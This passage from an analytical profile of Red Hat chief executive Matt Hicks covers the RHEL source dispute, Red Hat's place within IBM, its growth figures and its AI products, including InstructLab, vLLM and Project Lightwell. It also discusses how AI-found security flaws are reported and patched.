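Hicks defended the policy to Techzine in 2025, admitting that "it broke the internet for a bit". He said Red Hat had only stopped producing a downstream clone and moved its community upstream to CentOS Stream, where outsiders' contributions would improve RHEL. He held up as a model Amazon, which competes with Red Hat but builds its own Linux from Fedora and contributes work there. He added that individuals could run up to 16 free copies of RHEL, and that open source would not last unless somebody paid its engineers. He compared the decision to ones he makes for his children that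 they may not like.

Hicks was describing the end of CentOS Linux, announced in 2020. He told Techzine that anyone else was "free to fill the downstream clone bucket", but the 2023 limit had made that harder to do. His argument about paying engineers applies to both changes, but it supports Red Hat's refusal to make free copies itself better than it supports withdrawing code that others were already using to make them. He did not say whether the limit had brought in any new subscribers, which would be the most direct test of McGrath's commercial case.

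### What independence means within IBM

Red Hat has its own chief executive, brand, products and sales force, and it continues to work with IBM's competitors. Hicks told CRN that Red Hat was "infrastructure neutral" and had no cloud of its own, so it did not try to tie customers to one. He did expect the line between Red Hat and IBM to blur as IBM became more comfortable with open source, and he welcomed that.

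IBM's ownership is more visible in the organisation behind the products. The chief executive answers to Krishna, and IBM has taken over storage and middleware development and is absorbing much of the administration. Slashdot's *Red Hat Back-Office Team Moving To IBM From 2026* relayed a report by The Register that most staff in human resources, finance, accounting and law would transfer to IBM from 2026, or later in some countries for legal reasons. The heads of those teams would stay at Red Hat, along with engineering, product, sales and marketing. Some employees feared that IBM would then cut jobs that existed in both companies.

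Whitehurst's promise that Red Hat would remain a distinct unit therefore still holds for what customers deal with directly. It holds less well for employees, many of whom now work for IBM without having applied there.

### Growth under Hicks

In its biography of Hicks, IBM credits him with "a period of strong financial performance". Red Hat's revenue grew 12.6% in 2022, the year he took over, or 17.5% excluding exchange-rate effects, according to IBM's *2022 Annual Report*. IBM reported that Red Hat's revenue grew 8% in the last quarter of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew 11%, compared with 8% for all of IBM's software and 5% for IBM as a whole (IBM, 2026).

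Krishna gave a higher figure for the same quarter of 2026, but it was for bookings, whose growth at Red Hat he said had returned to the high teens (Kovar, 2026, *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*). Bookings measure the contracts customers sign in a period, while subscription revenue is recorded gradually over the contract's term. A customer who signs a three-year contract for $3 million may add the full sum to bookings at once but about $1 million a year to revenue. Krishna expected bookings growth at this rate to lead to good revenue growth, which had not yet happened.

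Growth is a poor measure of Hicks's performance. He was in charge for less than half of 2022, and much of that year's revenue came from subscriptions sold under Cormier. For the same reason, he can't take all the blame for the slowdown in the months that followed. IBM publishes Red Hat's growth but not its profit, so its results don't show how much the job cuts and transfers saved. Demand also depends on things outside his control. Krishna attributed some of the recent increase to companies rewriting their applications to use AI and needing somewhere to run them, which would help any supplier with a suitable platform.

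## Red Hat's AI products and his views on AI

Red Hat sells software that companies use to run AI models for their applications, and leaves building the strongest models to others. In an undated video interview for Red Hat, Hicks compared this to the company's work with Intel. Red Hat leaves foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies adapt) to IBM, just as it leaves chipmaking to Intel.

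He also said he was not a great fan of cloud services where a developer sends a request "and magic happens", because people can't learn from them. He had spent about two months on transformers, the design behind most language models, and wanted to see whether he could get an image classifier working offline on his laptop.

Red Hat announced its first AI products under Hicks in 2023. Computer Weekly described OpenShift AI as a standard base for building and running models. For Ansible Lightspeed, IBM trained its Watson Code Assistant to write playbooks, the instructions Ansible follows. The dispute over RHEL's source code began about a month later and somewhat overshadowed both.

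### InstructLab

Red Hat announced RHEL AI, a package for developing and running language models, at its conference in Denver on 7 May 2024. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), the package combined Granite, a family of open models from IBM Research, with tools based on the LAB (Large-scale Alignment for chatBots) method. InstructLab is the open-source project built around that method.

Suppose an insurer wants a model to answer questions about its claims rules. An employee who knows the rules supplies the documents and writes a few sample questions with answers. She files them in a taxonomy, a tree of the subjects the model should know. A second model, called the teacher, uses her samples to write many more questions and answers, and the software discards those that look wrong. The insurer then trains its own model further on the rest. This step, known as fine-tuning, changes the model's weights,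 the numbers that determine its output.

The employee doesn't need to know machine learning, which CRN's *Red Hat CEO Hicks* lists as one of the project's selling points. She also has to write far fewer examples than she otherwise would. But some of the teacher model's mistakes may get past the filter, and the insurer has to retrain the model when its rules change.

Hicks told ITPro in 2024 that "probably" 20 people had produced the labs and demonstrations for InstructLab, and that five of them had created the technology. He called the technology a breakthrough and saw his job as fostering such work and getting it in front of people. He didn't name the five or say how many worked for Red Hat, and Computer Weekly described the technology as IBM's.

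How open such models are is also debatable. Red Hat holds that a model can count as open source if its developer releases the weights under an open-source licence, even without the training data. The company argues that most people who improve a model adjust its weights and never touch the original data. This is a good argument about changing a model, but it is weaker when applied to understanding one, since tracing an error to its source would require the data. Hicks was attracted to Linux because he could read how other people had solved problems, which a student can't do with a model's weights.

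### Neural Magic and vLLM

In November 2024 Red Hat agreed to buy Neural Magic, which specialised in making models cheaper to run. One of its techniques was quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 shrinks a model with eight billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to about 8, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

Neural Magic was also a leading contributor to vLLM, open-source software started by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, for inference (running a trained model to produce answers). A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. To avoid repeating work, it keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the graphics processor's memory. Older systems reserved enough memory for the longest answer each user might get, and most of it went unused. vLLM allocates memory in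 small blocks as the answer grows.

A processor with room for the results of 40,000 tokens can serve ten requests at once if the software reserves space for 4,000 tokens per request. If the typical request needs only 800, vLLM can serve nearly 50 at once on the same hardware.

IBM's biography of Hicks credits him with leading the purchase and says that it secured Red Hat's leading position in vLLM. Red Hat doesn't own vLLM, and other companies contribute to it. Red Hat had taken a similar position in Kubernetes.

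### The current products and the case for small models

Red Hat released an inference server based on vLLM in May 2025. By October 2026 the company's website listed it as Red Hat AI Inference, alongside RHEL AI, OpenShift AI and Red Hat AI Enterprise. *Building AI the open source way* (Proffitt, 2026) appeared on the same site. On OpenShift, a model runs in a container like any other application, except that Kubernetes has to place it on a machine with a free graphics processor.

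Red Hat AI 3.4, presented at the company's 2026 conference in Atlanta, added what Fierce Network called a model-as-a-service offering. In this kind of service, one team in a company runs the models and the other teams send requests to them. OpenShift 5 followed in November 2026. Gillin (2026) reported in *Red Hat adds agentic AI operations, stronger security in OpenShift 5* that it uses AI agents to help operate the platform. Agents are programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps.

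Red Hat readily admitted to LeMagIT that virtualization still contributes more to OpenShift's growth than AI does (*Red Hat voit l'IA comme un cheval de Troie pour OpenShift*, 2026). Customers who leave VMware, the largest supplier of virtual machines, can move their virtual machines to OpenShift. LeMagIT called AI a way to persuade companies to modernise their existing applications.

Hicks argues for Red Hat's AI products mostly on cost. He told theCUBE (2025) that Red Hat wanted to lower the price of tokens with smaller, more efficient models. In December 2025, according to a digest of his interview with the technology show TBPN, he estimated that companies could move 70 to 80% of their spending on frontier models, the most capable ones, to smaller open models that cost about a hundredth as much to run. A company that spends $1 million a year on frontier models and moves three quarters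 of it would pay about $257,500.

The digest doesn't explain how he arrived at the estimate. The saving also depends on the small model doing the job well enough, which a company would have to test for each task. Red Hat has an obvious interest in companies running small models themselves, because it can sell them subscriptions, whereas it generally earns nothing when a customer uses a frontier model through another company's service. In August 2026 Hicks made a similar case about hardware. Memory was scarce and expensive, and he told Millward, in *Red Hat CEO* (2026), that companies would have to be "pretty good at containers" to use their AI machines well.

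### Lightwell

Red Hat's largest AI commitment is to help secure code written by others. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source groups access to Mythos, a model that finds security flaws. Ashesh Badani, Red Hat's chief product officer, told The Stack in *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos* that customers with access to Mythos began to wonder how exposed they were. Red Hat offered to help with its own products, but the customers wanted assurance about all the open-source packages they ran.

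On 28 May 2026 Red Hat and IBM announced Project Lightwell and committed $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to it. Eleven financial companies, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Visa, were early adopters. Red Hat had about 20,000 employees in total in 2023, so many of the engineers must work for IBM. The announcement doesn't give the number who would work on Lightwell full time.

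Lightwell supplies patches for versions of open-source software that companies still use but the original developers may no longer repair. For example, a bank may have built its payment system on an old version of a Java library. Red Hat says that when someone finds a flaw in the library, the bank has had three bad options: upgrade and risk breaking the system, write its own patch and maintain a private version indefinitely, or leave the flaw unpatched.

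With Lightwell, the bank can report the flaw to Red Hat, which works out how serious it is and writes a patch for that exact version. Adapting a fix to an older version is called backporting. Red Hat discusses the fix with the upstream project, builds the corrected library on its own machines and signs it digitally so the bank can check where it came from. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes this procedure for Clearinghouse Premier, the more expensive of the two subscriptions. The other, Lightwell Network, provides a catalogue of finished patches.

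The Network went on sale in July 2026 with more than 6,500 repaired packages in languages including Java and Python, according to Red Hat. Red Hat at first offered Premier only to financial companies, then opened it to any enterprise on 6 October. On 1 December, IBM and Red Hat began offering the Network through Amazon's marketplace. It's unclear how well Lightwell covers Python. Red Hat listed the language at the July launch, but Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act*, included it among the languages still to come.

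IBM (2026) told investors that Lightwell had made more than 7,500 patches available in its first two weeks. This figure counts the patches customers could download, not those they installed. It is also not a count of distinct flaws, since one flaw may need a patch for each old version of a library. Red Hat gave a more informative figure in October, when it said it had fixed over 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries.

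Outside assessments have focused more on the business model than on the quality of the patches. Ashley (2026), in *IBM and Red Hat Bet $5B on Curating the Open Source Supply*, saw Lightwell as extending the RHEL subscription to every library an application depends on. He thought it could save companies from each fixing the same flaw, if enough of them joined. But he warned that open source could split into a trusted tier for subscribers and an unsupported one for everyone else. His firm, Futurum, works with many of the vendors it covers, so his warning is more notable than his praise.

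Red Hat says it submits its fixes upstream, where anyone can use them. But subscribers get them first, and The Stack found that Red Hat had not decided how long others would wait. Upstream developers may also delay or reject fixes for versions they no longer maintain. Badani said that Red Hat did not want to maintain its own versions of projects while it waited, and that it might have to become more involved in some projects.

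### Patches before explanations

In the August 2026 interview with Millward, Hicks said AI had changed how open-source developers need to handle security flaws. They used to describe a flaw openly when they found it, because many flaws were so hard to exploit that the description did little harm. But AI is good at finding flaws and at building exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. Some flaws that nobody could really exploit five years ago are now "trivially exploitable", he said. Developers therefore have to release patches first and share details in "smaller trusted circles" until others have had a chance to install the patches.

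This order reduces the danger but does not remove it. A patch to open-source code is public, so an attacker can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. Users are safe from this only if they receive the patch before it becomes public, which is the purpose of the trusted circle. Red Hat now sells places in such a circle through Clearinghouse Premier, which gives members early notice of flaws. Hicks's reasoning is sound, but it also supports buying a product his company sells.

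Hicks predicted that open source would end up with "the best software development practices in the world" because everyone can see its code, which would force developers to improve. He added that people could no longer simply trust whatever they download from the internet. In his view, makers of closed software face the same flaws, but outsiders see less of them.

Early evidence suggests that few flaws are being repaired. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck counted 37,966 entries at the start of November. Anthropic had marked 217 of them as fixed. Since early September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

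VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its comparison makes the record look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the count against Anthropic's own summary and found that the company had reported only 5,087 of the flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had released fixes for 629. That is about 12% of those reported, which still leaves many known flaws unfixed, while VulnCheck's figures work out at 0.6% of all the flaws found.

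Human review is the bottleneck both for those reporting flaws and for the projects receiving the reports. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's staff had reviewed about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidate flaws. Some projects have agreed to take unchecked reports, which moves the work of checking them to their maintainers. According to VulnCheck, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. Because it receives so many reports, curl has since late October required those of low and medium severity to be made publicly, a move in the opposite direction from the one Hicks recommends.

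Other results are more favourable to Hicks. Cornelißen runs a small service that checks each flaw before reporting it, and he says projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Together with the 400 Java flaws, this suggests that open-source projects can fix flaws quickly when someone checks them first or writes the patch. VulnCheck also found that attackers had so far exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic.

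Hicks gave no date for his forecast, and repair rates measure only one part of good practice. By November 2026, AI had helped much more with finding flaws than with fixing them. It is harder to test whether open source will end up ahead of closed software, because companies that repair their own code in private don't publish comparable records.

### Programmers, contributors and the limits of his public views

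In 2025 Hicks told FutureCIO that current AI models "are better programmers than I probably ever have been", and that this was "not a great feeling" after 30 years of writing code. He now tries to direct models to produce better software than he could write alone. At Red Hat's conference in Boston that May, he urged the audience to shape AI rather than fight it. He makes the same appeal in a post under his own name, where he compares shaping AI to how people shaped open source. He conceded to FutureCIO that many people don't like this much change.

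A year later, Red Hat and IBM said in the Lightwell announcement that they valued engineers while many technology companies were using AI to reduce the number of engineers they employed. The closure in China came about two months later, though Red Hat did not attribute it to AI.

In a 2025 interview with Techzine, Hicks named AI as one of the things that "threaten the sustainability of open source". Techzine linked this to his worry about people who clone projects and contribute nothing back, but the link is the reporter's paraphrase, and Hicks didn't explain how AI would do the damage. One possibility is that companies will use models to reproduce what a project does without joining it. Like Red Hat's complaint about those who rebuilt RHEL, this one serves the company's interest, though it is awkward coming from a chief executive who sells AI software.

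There is no known statement by Hicks on AI regulation or catastrophic risk from AI, though he may have addressed either subject. He told FutureCIO that technology has to work for people or it can have terrible outcomes, but his example was technology that excludes too many people.
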